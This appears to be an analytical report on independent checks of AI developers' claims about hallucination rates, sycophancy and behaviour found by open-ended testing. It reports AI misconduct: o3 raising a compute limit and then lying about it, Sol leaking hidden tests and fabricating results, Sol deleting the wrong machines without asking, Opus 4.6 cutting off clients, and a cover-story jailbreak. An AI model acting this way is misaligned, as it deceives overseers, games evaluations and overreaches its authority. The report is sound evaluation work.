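In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. This could bias the grading of other OpenAI models, although short factual answers leave less room for bias than essays would.

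Artificial Analysis has also published some of the new questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points below those on the private ones. A developer that doubts its score can therefore run the public questions itself to get a good idea of whether the score is right.

### What the 4.2% and the 51% measure

Artificial Analysis' figure of 51% is for Astra at maximum reasoning effort on the original test. It does not mean that half of Astra's answers were false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gives Astra an index of 43 at the next effort level down. If the index was about the same at maximum effort, Astra answered about 62% of the questions correctly, and the rest follows from the definitions:

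wrong answers = 38% × 0.51 ≈ 19% of all questions

index = 62 − 19 = 43

Astra gave partially correct answers or abstained on the other 19% or so. Excluding those questions, it got about 24% wrong.

Changing the denominator brings 51% down to 19%, which is still more than four times 4.2%. Differences in the questions probably account for the rest of the gap. OpenAI does not define its internal benchmark in the launch post, and the 4.2% may not concern facts about the world at all. OpenAI lists it in a table of alignment results, next to tests of whether Astra oversteps its authority or gets around restrictions. In the accompanying text, OpenAI describes a "capability hallucination" test of whether a model misstates what it can do, for example by claiming access to a tool it lacks. It says Astra is three times less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make such false claims. The ratio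 on the internal benchmark is similar, since Sol's score of 12.2% is 2.9 times Astra's.

That match is suggestive, but it could be a coincidence. The Astra card's hallucination section covers only conversations that users flagged. If the 4.2% came from that test, it would be surprisingly low, because OpenAI chose material that models tend to get wrong.

The figure came without a definition, so readers took it as a general error rate. The Next Web (2026) reported only that Astra's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. If OpenAI's benchmark measures false claims about Astra's own abilities, Artificial Analysis' result can neither confirm nor refute the figure. To check it fairly, outside testers would have to ask Astra about its tools and limits, then compare the answers with what it could actually do.

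### The figure that changed and changed back

Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post, which show roughly when OpenAI changed Astra's figure from 4.2% to 2% and back. The first copy, from 2:23 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Astra's figure was the same in the fifth copy, from 3:11 p.m., but by 5:20 p.m. the post gave 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol. The original figures were back by the following evening and are still there.

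The revision made Astra's improvement over Sol look larger. Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's in the original figures and 4.7 times in the revised ones. But both rates fell, Sol's by 2.8 points and Astra's by 2.2. A stricter check for false alarms by the grader, or the removal of some faulty questions, would lower both rates by similar amounts. Rerunning Astra until it scored better would not explain Sol's improvement, unless OpenAI had done the same for Sol.

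OpenAI has not explained this change beyond its general statement about making fixes. It had also taken the post down temporarily after first publishing it. It told Forlini the cause was a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally said that it could not disclose the reason but that the removal was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

The card does not settle the matter, and its change log has no entries about hallucinations up to 29 September. OpenAI added a footnote to the launch post to explain a disputed score for Sol on a computer security test, but not one for the hallucination benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that companies should report what has changed about a test whenever they revise a score.

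### Knowing more and guessing more

The latest results show how much abstention affects the hallucination rate. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, 68%, and a net score (formerly the index) of 46. It therefore got 22% of all questions wrong (68 − 46). Dividing that by the 32% it failed to get right gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%.

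Argon answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Its net score is no higher than Fable 5.1's, and with so few wrong answers to subtract, its accuracy can't be above about 49%. Argon seldom states a falsehood because it usually abstains or gives a partial answer when it doesn't have the full answer, so those two rates alone don't show that it is far more knowledgeable.

The hallucination rate is useless on its own, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In September 2026, the model with the lowest rate on the original test, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The index is harder to exploit, since a model that always abstains scores zero. But when Artificial Analysis first published results for 36 models, a score of zero would have placed fourth.

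The hallucination rate also puts models that know more at a disadvantage. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, and as accuracy rises, those questions become fewer and more obscure. On the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions, more than it got right. Fable 5.1 got 67% right and 24% wrong, which gives it a rate of about 73%. Fable's rate is almost three times Haiku's, though the two models gave nearly the same number of wrong answers.

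The best choice of model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. The net score subtracts a full point for each wrong answer, which puts Carbon eight points ahead of Fable 5.1. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point, in which case both models would score about 57. Someone looking for leads to check might well prefer Fable 5.1, while someone who will act on the answer without checking it should prefer Carbon.

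Fable 5.1's score may include answers from another Claude model. Artificial Analysis labels it "Default Fallback" because Anthropic's safeguards pass some questions to that model, whose answers count towards the result. The label doesn't show how many answers came from the other model. If the safeguards refused those questions instead, each refusal would count as an abstention, which would lower Fable 5.1's hallucination rate and perhaps its accuracy. The published score is still a fair guide for customers, since they get the same mixture of models, but it is less reliable as evidence about how Anthropic trained Fable 5.1.

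### Checking developers' claims of improvement

Artificial Analysis' results can be compared with OpenAI's claims about its own models. The table gives results from the original version of AA-Omniscience. The hallucination rates come from Artificial Analysis or are calculated from its published scores. Figures marked "about" are estimates based on the definitions above, and the last column excludes partially correct answers.

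| Model and reasoning effort | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | about 35% | about 33% | 51% | about 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 86% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | about 58% | about 39% | 92% | about 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | about 62% | about 19% | 51% | about 24% |

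The results support OpenAI's claim in the system card that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than Sol. Astra's hallucination rate was 41 points lower, and its accuracy was 4 points higher. Wrong answers as a share of all questions also fell by about half, so the improvement doesn't depend on the tester's choice of denominator.

Astra answered 19% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 39% for Sol. Most of the drop came from Astra more often abstaining or giving a partially correct answer instead of a wrong one. If Astra had kept Sol's hallucination rate of 92%, its extra knowledge would have reduced wrong answers only to about 35%.

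This is fairly strong confirmation, because Artificial Analysis used a very different set of questions, without the bias of OpenAI's user-flagged conversations. But it does not confirm OpenAI's finding that the gains were largest at very low reasoning settings, because Artificial Analysis' comparison with Sol was at the maximum setting.

On at least some measures, outside results for GPT-5.5 conflict with the improvement OpenAI claimed. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, when OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT, it reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. It also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

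Artificial Analysis found in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 at very high reasoning effort had the best accuracy of any model it had tested, 57%, but an index of only 20. Its hallucination rate was 86%, up from 51% for GPT-5.1 the previous November, when Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked that model second on its new index. The share of all questions answered wrong rose slightly, from about 33% for GPT-5.1 to 37% for GPT-5.5.

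These results contradict the idea that OpenAI's models hallucinated less with each release. They don't disprove OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 Instant, because Artificial Analysis tested a different model and OpenAI compared Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant rather than GPT-5.1. The contradiction also depends on how the hallucination rate is calculated. Counting only definite answers, GPT-5.5 was wrong 39% of the time, compared with about 49% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 answered many more questions correctly than GPT-5.1, but it was much less likely to decline to answer when it didn't have the correct answer.

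GPT-5.5 was an improvement for users who always get an answer and have to decide whether to believe it, but a step back for those who rely on the model to say when it isn't sure. Readers can't see this kind of change in OpenAI's percentages for GPT-5.5 Instant, which count false claims but don't show how often the model should have abstained. If a developer published the shares of correct, wrong, partial and abstaining answers, readers could calculate whichever rate they needed and check the developer's claims much more easily.

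## Sycophancy measured by outsiders

A model can also mislead people by agreeing with them. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users soon complained that it flattered them. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

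OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin" and quoted OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

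OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a fuller account. The model update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In OpenAI's tests before release, the model did well on fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests that informed that decision measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user trial may even have favoured sycophancy, because people who enjoy flattery tend to prefer the more flattering model.

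No system card appears to have covered the update. OpenAI said that it described its safety tests in cards for "big new launches", and that it didn't proactively announce this update because it expected the change to be subtle. The complaints therefore didn't contradict any published claim about the new version. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, so the card from the model's launch was a poor guide to what people were using. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

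### Four behaviours with one name

Testers use "sycophancy" for at least four behaviours: giving up a correct answer when the user objects, accepting a false premise, praising too much, and endorsing harmful conduct or delusions. A model can show one of these often and another rarely.

SycEval, a benchmark that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models give in when users push back. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, report that the models in the SycEval study replaced their first answer with the user's 58.2% of the time. Changing an answer is a fault only if the first answer was better, so this rate alone doesn't show how often the models were wrong to change.

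An example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and the user objects to every answer. If the model then changes 160 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 120 wrong ones, it has changed 28% of its answers and ends up with 760 right. Suppose another version changes only 40 right answers to wrong ones but corrects only 20 wrong ones. It has changed 6% of its answers and ends up with 780 right. The second version changes its answers almost four fifths less often, but its accuracy after the objections is only two percentage points higher.

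False premises need a different test, because the user hasn't objected to anything. For GPT-5, OpenAI used AbstentionBench, which includes ill-posed and unanswerable questions. GPT-5's reasoning model abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, a modest improvement on o3's 44%. OpenAI reports this result under deception rather than sycophancy, so anyone who read only the system card's sycophancy section would miss it.

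Rankings can reverse between tests. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of the eight models tested, while Fanous and colleagues had found it the most sycophantic of the models they tested. Cheng's group measured how models respond to people seeking personal advice, where there is often no correct answer for the model to abandon. Saying that one model is less sycophantic than another means little unless the tester specifies which behaviour they measured.

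### What the system cards measure

OpenAI bases its sycophancy claims for GPT-5 on two measurements. In an offline test, it gave the models a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's faster model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common in the faster model's replies than in GPT-4o's for free users, and 75% less common for paying users.

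Neither result shows how often GPT-5 was sycophantic. OpenAI does not explain in the card's sycophancy section whether 0.052 is a share of replies or an average severity. The figures from live traffic are relative, with no starting rate, so a 75% fall could be from one reply in 10 to one in 40, or from one in 1,000 to one in 4,000.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. This is a reasonable way to reduce sycophancy, but it makes the offline result less informative. If the training and test graders missed the same kinds of flattery, the model could have learned to avoid only the kinds that both detected. OpenAI doesn't say how similar the two graders were. The trials with real users used fresh conversations, but they could share this weakness if OpenAI graded them the same way. An outside test with a different definition of sycophancy is therefore especially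 useful.

OpenAI's later cards focus on problems related to sycophancy. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but no sycophancy score alongside them. OpenAI found the model largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant on these tests, though somewhat worse on emotional reliance, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on all three tests. The tests count replies that break OpenAI's policies, so a reply that praises a bad business plan would probably pass.

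Anthropic defines sycophancy as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less sycophantic overall than previously released models. It bases this on an automated audit in which one AI model plays the user, or sets up some other scenario, and another scores the result. Each tested model went through about 4,100 sessions. Claude Mythos 5, the new model's predecessor, did the scoring.

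The judge scored nearly every session for sycophancy, including the many that were about something else, so the average score can change little even when sycophancy changes a lot. If only 5% of sessions were likely to elicit flattery, a drop from 6 to 3 out of 10 in those sessions would lower the overall average by just 0.15. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

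Anthropic scores the encouragement of delusions separately, as an extreme form of sycophancy. The new model was broadly similar to other recent models on that measure, so its improvement did not extend to the most dangerous behaviour. It was also less honest under pressure, complying more often with system prompts that instructed it to lie. This suggests that training a model to flatter less won't necessarily make it truthful, although obeying such prompts isn't sycophancy towards the user.

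Less agreement isn't always better, because a model could do well on a test that only penalises praise by discouraging everyone. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

### ELEPHANT and the choice of a human baseline

The best-known outside test of social sycophancy is ELEPHANT, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Social Sycophancy*. They borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. They define a model as socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much, either by affirming the user or by avoiding criticism and firm advice.

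The researchers put 3,027 questions on topics such as relationships and loneliness to eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer showed a given behaviour. The human figures come from answers that people had written to the same questions.

| Behaviour | Models' average | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Uses hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
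| Suggests only coping or reflection, not real change | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 90% | 60% |

Cheng and colleagues report that, across these results, models preserved face 47% more than humans, where 47% is the average gap in percentage points. The models showed these behaviours about 2.6 times as often as humans did.

An acceptance rate of 90% is less damning given that people accepted the user's assumptions 60% of the time, perhaps usually because there was nothing wrong with them. But the human answers are not a neutral standard. Many of the quoted ones are blunt and brief, such as telling someone to end a relationship. A therapist or a close friend would probably reassure people more often, and a test based on their answers would make the models look less sycophantic. Length may also play a part, since a long answer has more room for a reassuring sentence and the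 grader only records whether the behaviour is present. Cheng and colleagues say they don't treat the human answers as the truth.

The test of moral judgements used a firmer standard, the top comment on each of 2,000 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Every top comment had said yes, but the models sided with the poster in 42% of cases on average, with a range of 18% to 65%. For example, GPT-4o commended someone's intentions after they left bags of rubbish hanging in a park that had no bins.

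This is good evidence that models are often too lenient, although an ideal model wouldn't score zero. If the top comment were wrong about a tenth of the posts, a perfectly fair model would disagree with it 10% of the time. Such errors could explain part of an 18% rate, but little of a 65% rate.

A model can also score low on sycophancy because its answers are incoherent. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies ELEPHANT to models at different stages of training, and many answers from the earliest stage were garbled. The paper therefore also gives results for only those answers that another grader found coherent and relevant, which seems a sensible check for any sycophancy test.

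### The same model in an app and through the API

Most outside tests query models through the API, although most people use an app. Klem and Peters compared the two by giving four models the same ELEPHANT prompts both ways. They used 1,000 posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be at fault, and 1,000 pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. With repeats, they collected 57,000 responses. None of the models was its developer's most capable when the study appeared in November 2026, but they were much newer than those in the original ELEPHANT study.

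| Model | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These figures combine four measures: reassurance, softened criticism, acceptance of the user's framing, and siding with both parties to a conflict. ChatGPT accepted the user's framing 30 percentage points more often in the app but offered reassurance at about the same rate. Claude's largest increase, 31 points, was in softened criticism.

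Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the apps and the API, because Klem and Peters ran every prompt three times in the apps and reached the same conclusion each time for 15 of 16 comparisons. They could not identify the cause. The apps may have system prompts that ask for a warmer tone, or may route requests differently, and the researchers couldn't match ChatGPT's reasoning effort between the app and the API. An outside test through the API may therefore seriously understate the sycophancy the public sees. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies had relied mainly on APIs.

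DeepSeek was much less sycophantic in its app than through its API on one measure, but not on others. In the test for moral sycophancy, the model reads pairs of posts and judges whether each post's author was in the wrong. Clearing both authors counts as sycophantic. DeepSeek did this for 82.3% of pairs through the API but only 43.0% in the app. Yet it accepted users' framing at about the same rate in both, and softened its criticism slightly more often in the app. Whether the app appears less sycophantic than the API therefore depends on which form of sycophancy is tested.

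Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's app seems more principled in its moral judgements. That may be right, but the app could also just be harsher. A model that ignored the details and cleared each author with probability q would clear both authors in q² of the pairs. That is about 83% of pairs when q is 91% and about 44% when q is 66%, so a general shift towards blame could produce nearly the whole drop. In that case, the share of pairs in which DeepSeek blamed both authors would have risen from about 1% to 12%. Comparing that share across the app and the API would help to separate fairness from harshness.

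Another weakness of the measure is that sometimes nobody is to blame. In one of the study's examples, a 15-year-old got angry because their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. Clearing both of them seems defensible. The models had to choose between two verdicts without explaining themselves, so they couldn't call it a misunderstanding. This could inflate every model's rate, but it can't explain why the same model gave such different results in the app.

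### Long conversations

Testing a single reply can't show whether a model would give way after an hour of argument. Even a small chance of giving way in each reply adds up over many replies, as it does over repeated jailbreak attempts. It is hard to predict how fast the risk grows, because a model that has agreed once may be less likely to disagree later, and one that has objected may keep objecting.

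Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 20-turn conversations, according to Klem and Peters' summary. An AI model played the user in 14 scenarios, some of them high-risk, and a grader scored every reply for nine behaviours, including harmful advice and the reinforcement of delusions. For sycophancy, the grader rated the intensity of overt praise on a scale up to 3. GPT-4o averaged 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 averaged 0.77 through the API and 0.78 in ChatGPT.

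In this study the app was no more sycophantic than the API. For GPT-4o it was apparently less so, though the researchers reported no test of whether that difference could be due to chance. These results don't contradict those of Klem and Peters, who used newer models and mostly measured subtler behaviour than praise. An app could discourage gushing compliments and still make the model slower to criticise.

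Developers have moved towards longer tests too. OpenAI's mental health tests for Astra use simulated users whose messages depend on what the model has said, and the grader checks every reply instead of only the last. Anthropic's audit also includes conversations with many turns, but the company acknowledges that the audit has limited coverage of very long ones, where a user's delusion would have the most time to grow.

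### How the claims compare with outside results

OpenAI's main claim for GPT-5, that it was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, holds up well on praise. Kirgis and colleagues found that its intensity was 61% lower through the API and 53% lower in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported larger reductions of 69% and 75%, but these measure how common sycophancy was in ordinary traffic. The two sets of figures are broadly consistent.

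The results for ChatGPT-5.3 suggest a limit to that improvement. A model can stop praising its users excessively and still avoid telling them they behaved badly. Klem and Peters didn't test GPT-4o, so their results can't show whether ChatGPT had become better or worse at this since 2025. But the results make it hard to read the GPT-5 card as evidence that OpenAI had largely solved sycophancy. OpenAI didn't claim that it had, and wrote that it planned to keep working on the problem.

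The sharpest apparent conflict concerns Claude. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of real conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The study found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, compared with the 63.8% that Klem and Peters found for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the app.

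Both figures could easily be right. Klem and Peters chose situations in which a model is likely to be too kind, while most people who ask for advice have probably done nothing wrong. Suppose users are at fault in 10% of conversations, and Claude wrongly supports them in 60% of those but is never sycophantic otherwise. The overall rate would be only 6%, even though Claude wrongly supported most of the people who needed criticism. Anthropic's results by topic fit this explanation. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships, the topic closest to the Reddit posts, and 38% for spirituality.

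Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 is less sycophantic than earlier models has weaker outside support, because none of these studies tested Fable 5.1. To check the claim, outsiders could run Fable 5.1 and an older Claude model in the app on the same ELEPHANT prompts. They would also need a separate test for delusions, where Anthropic reported little change.

OpenAI has not published a sycophancy score for GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in 2026, so outsiders have nothing to compare their own scores with. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and it may well be doing so without publishing the results.

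## Behaviour that outsiders found and the card did not report

Testers who re-run a benchmark or attempt a jailbreak have a particular failure in mind, but some failures are unexpected. ChatGPT's users, for example, noticed GPT-4o's flattery before OpenAI had a test for it. Testers can look for unexpected failures through open-ended search, in which people or AI agents hold many varied conversations with a model and software then groups the outputs and flags the odd ones.

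Outside testers can show that a behaviour occurs, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it or whether the developer already knew about it. A card may omit a behaviour only because the developer never looked for it, so a discovery usually adds to the card rather than contradicting it.

### From a prompt to a confirmed finding

Testers need at least a broad idea of what counts as a problem before they can search for one. In 2026, researchers in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, started from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document of about 30,000 words on how Claude should behave. They split it into 205 testable rules.

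They then used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, to run the conversations. For each rule, an AI auditor made up a scenario that might lead the model to break it, and acted it out over up to 30 turns, with simulated tools where needed. A grader scored each transcript on 38 dimensions. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts separately to decide which contained real violations.

The reviewer did not confirm most of the grader's flags. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers collected 205 transcripts, of which the grader flagged 20 and the reviewer confirmed four. Some false flags are to be expected, because each transcript received 38 scores, for a total of 7,790. A grader that wrongly gave a bad score once in 400 times would produce about 19 false flags.

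Even a confirmed transcript is only one conversation, so a careful tester would run the same prompts again to see if the behaviour recurs, and reword them in case the auditor had led the model into it. The tester would also check any claims against facts outside the transcript, such as which tools the model really had. The MATS researchers skipped the repeats because of the cost, and they warn that Petri's results are noisy.

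OpenAI uses AI models to search real ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for points at which the user's mood got worse. It then uses the models to assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong, and groups the results by theme. This is much closer to ordinary use than anything outsiders can do, but it is better at finding behaviour that annoys people than behaviour they enjoy, so it would probably have missed much of GPT-4o's flattery.

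### o3 and the laptop it did not have

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 by having people and AI agents hold more than 1,000 conversations with it. In 71 of the transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop. Transluce published its findings on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3.

The 71 claims about a laptop were unusually easy to check because o3 has no laptop, so all of them were false. A claim just to have run Python code is harder to check, because o3 can do that in ChatGPT and a tester has to find out whether the tool was switched on.

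OpenAI's card for o3 has a section on hallucinations, but the tests there used short factual questions, which can't show whether a model gives a false account of its own actions. OpenAI said only that more research was needed to explain why o3 made more claims than o1.

The card's closest match to the invented code runs comes from Apollo Research, which tested o3 for deception before release. In one test, Apollo gave o3 100 credits of computing time and told it not to change the limit. o3 raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had kept to the original. Apollo warned that o3 might also mislead users about its mistakes. However, Apollo had strongly nudged the model to pursue a goal it was given, so a reader could have attributed the lie to that pressure. Neither section mentions invented code runs.

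Transluce's finding therefore adds to the card without contradicting it. Apollo's results had shown that o3 could lie about what it had done, but not that it might explain an answer by claiming to have used a computer that did not exist.

The finding also may not have applied to the model customers got. ARC Prize's results show that o3 changed a great deal between OpenAI's December preview and the April release, and the version Transluce tested may also have differed from the released one. Repeating the prompts from the 71 transcripts on the released model would have settled this.

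### Why the number of examples is not a rate

Dividing 71 by 1,000 suggests that o3 claimed to have a laptop in up to 7% of the conversations in Transluce's search. Someone who gets one strange answer will naturally try to get more like it, which helps in exploring a behaviour but makes the search a poor way to estimate how common it is.

It is easier to work out a minimum. Suppose a certain type of request makes up a share s of ordinary use, and the model misbehaves on a share r of a random sample of those requests. Then:

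rate in ordinary use ≥ s × r

If 2% of requests ask for a result that requires computation, and the model falsely claims to have run code in 10% of those, it does so in at least 0.2% of all requests, or one in 500. The true rate could be higher, because other types of request may trigger the same behaviour. Outsiders can measure how often the model makes false claims on this type of request, but they usually have to guess how common such requests are, since only the developer knows what people ask.

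Transluce has proposed a more general method. It puts a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's answers fit a plain-language description, according to *Transluce*, a profile of the lab on the mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown.

An honest developer can also miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a developer who examines 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. A million conversations after release would contain about 100 cases. Some of the affected users would probably post screenshots, and the developer would appear to have hidden the behaviour.

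### Petri and SURF compared with the Claude cards

The MATS researchers compared their results with the system cards for four Claude models and GPT-5.2. The clearest difference was in Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported in its card that the model had refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test. But when Petri's auditor presented a request as a training exercise, the model wrote about 600 lines of working code for attacking industrial control systems.

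Both results can be right. Refusing 150 requests out of 150 puts the failure rate for requests of that kind below about 2%, by the rule of three, but that limit does not cover a long conversation with a cover story. Readers who took "100%" to mean that Opus 4.5 would not write malicious code were wrong, as one transcript showed.

Petri also revealed behaviour that is hard to test with single questions. Claude Opus 4.6, playing a customer service agent called Megan Rivera, denied being an AI five times when a customer asked. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude must not deny this to someone who sincerely wants to know, but it should also follow most instructions from the business that deploys it. In another scenario, Opus 4.6 was monitoring a computer network at night when it noticed unusual activity, which was actually a routine backup. It waited about three minutes for a reply from its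 supervisors, then cut off 2,400 clients.

The researchers also tested the most important rules with a second tool, SURF (Murray et al., 2025), which is especially good at finding violations that a user can trigger reliably. For some rules, SURF found violations that Petri had missed, so finding no violations with Petri is weak evidence that a model follows a rule.

SURF's main finding was that Claude models make things up, including data, citations and mathematical reasoning. Fabricated claims accounted for 72% of the violations it found for Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic had reported improvement on hallucination in that model's card.

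The 72% is a share of the violations found, not of all Sonnet 4.6's answers, and it does not show that fabrication had become more common. Suppose a search found 200 violations in an older model, 100 of them fabrications, and the same search found 50 in a newer model, 36 of them fabrications. The share would have risen from 50% to 72%, although the number of fabrications had fallen by almost two thirds. This happens when a developer reduces other violations faster than fabrication.

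SURF's result is therefore compatible with Anthropic's claim, but it points to fabrication as a main concern, which neither Petri nor the cards had done.

Anthropic and OpenAI, in turn, had reported problems in their cards that neither tool could have found. An outsider who can only converse with a model will miss most of them. In some cases, a model broke one of its strictest rules while operating a computer through its screen. The cards also gave success rates for prompt injection and test results on dangerous biology and chemistry. Other findings depended on access to the model's internals or training, such as evidence that its written reasoning did not match how it had reached an answer.

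Petri's violation rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often users will see violations, because every scenario was an attempt to make the model fail. The fall from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2% for Sonnet 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance. Sonnet 4.6 had four violations in 205 transcripts and Opus 4.6 had seven in 238, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

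How much misbehaviour outsiders find also depends on whose rules they apply, so they need to say which rules they used. GPT-5.2 broke Anthropic's rules in 15% of transcripts, but broke OpenAI's rules in 3.6% at medium reasoning effort. The auditing models also differed, but much of the gap probably reflects differences in what each company wants from its model.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

Evaluation cheating means getting a high test score in a way the rules do not allow, such as finding the answer key. Testers often find it while trying to measure something else, and it can make that measurement invalid.

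This happened when METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and works out the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it isn't how long the model can keep running.

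METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
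|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

A simplified curve helps explain why the estimates are so far apart. Suppose the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is 1/(1 + t/h), where h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is 50%. For an eight-hour task, a horizon of 11.3 hours implies a success rate of 59%, 71 hours implies 90%, and 270 hours implies 97%. With only a few tasks that long, nobody could reliably tell 90% from 97%, so rescoring a handful of attempts can add hundreds of hours to the estimate.

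None of the three methods is satisfactory. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look less capable than it is, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on the developer's own numbers, which an independent test is supposed to check.

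### What OpenAI had disclosed about Sol

OpenAI's card did report the cheating. METR tested Sol before its release and published its results on 26 June 2026, as OpenAI was starting a limited preview for trusted partners. R&D World quoted the card's admission that OpenAI had seen "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". The same admission appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July.

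OpenAI gave examples as well. In one, Sol changed a research draft to say it had computed and checked an equation when it knew it hadn't. In another, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted work from three others without asking.

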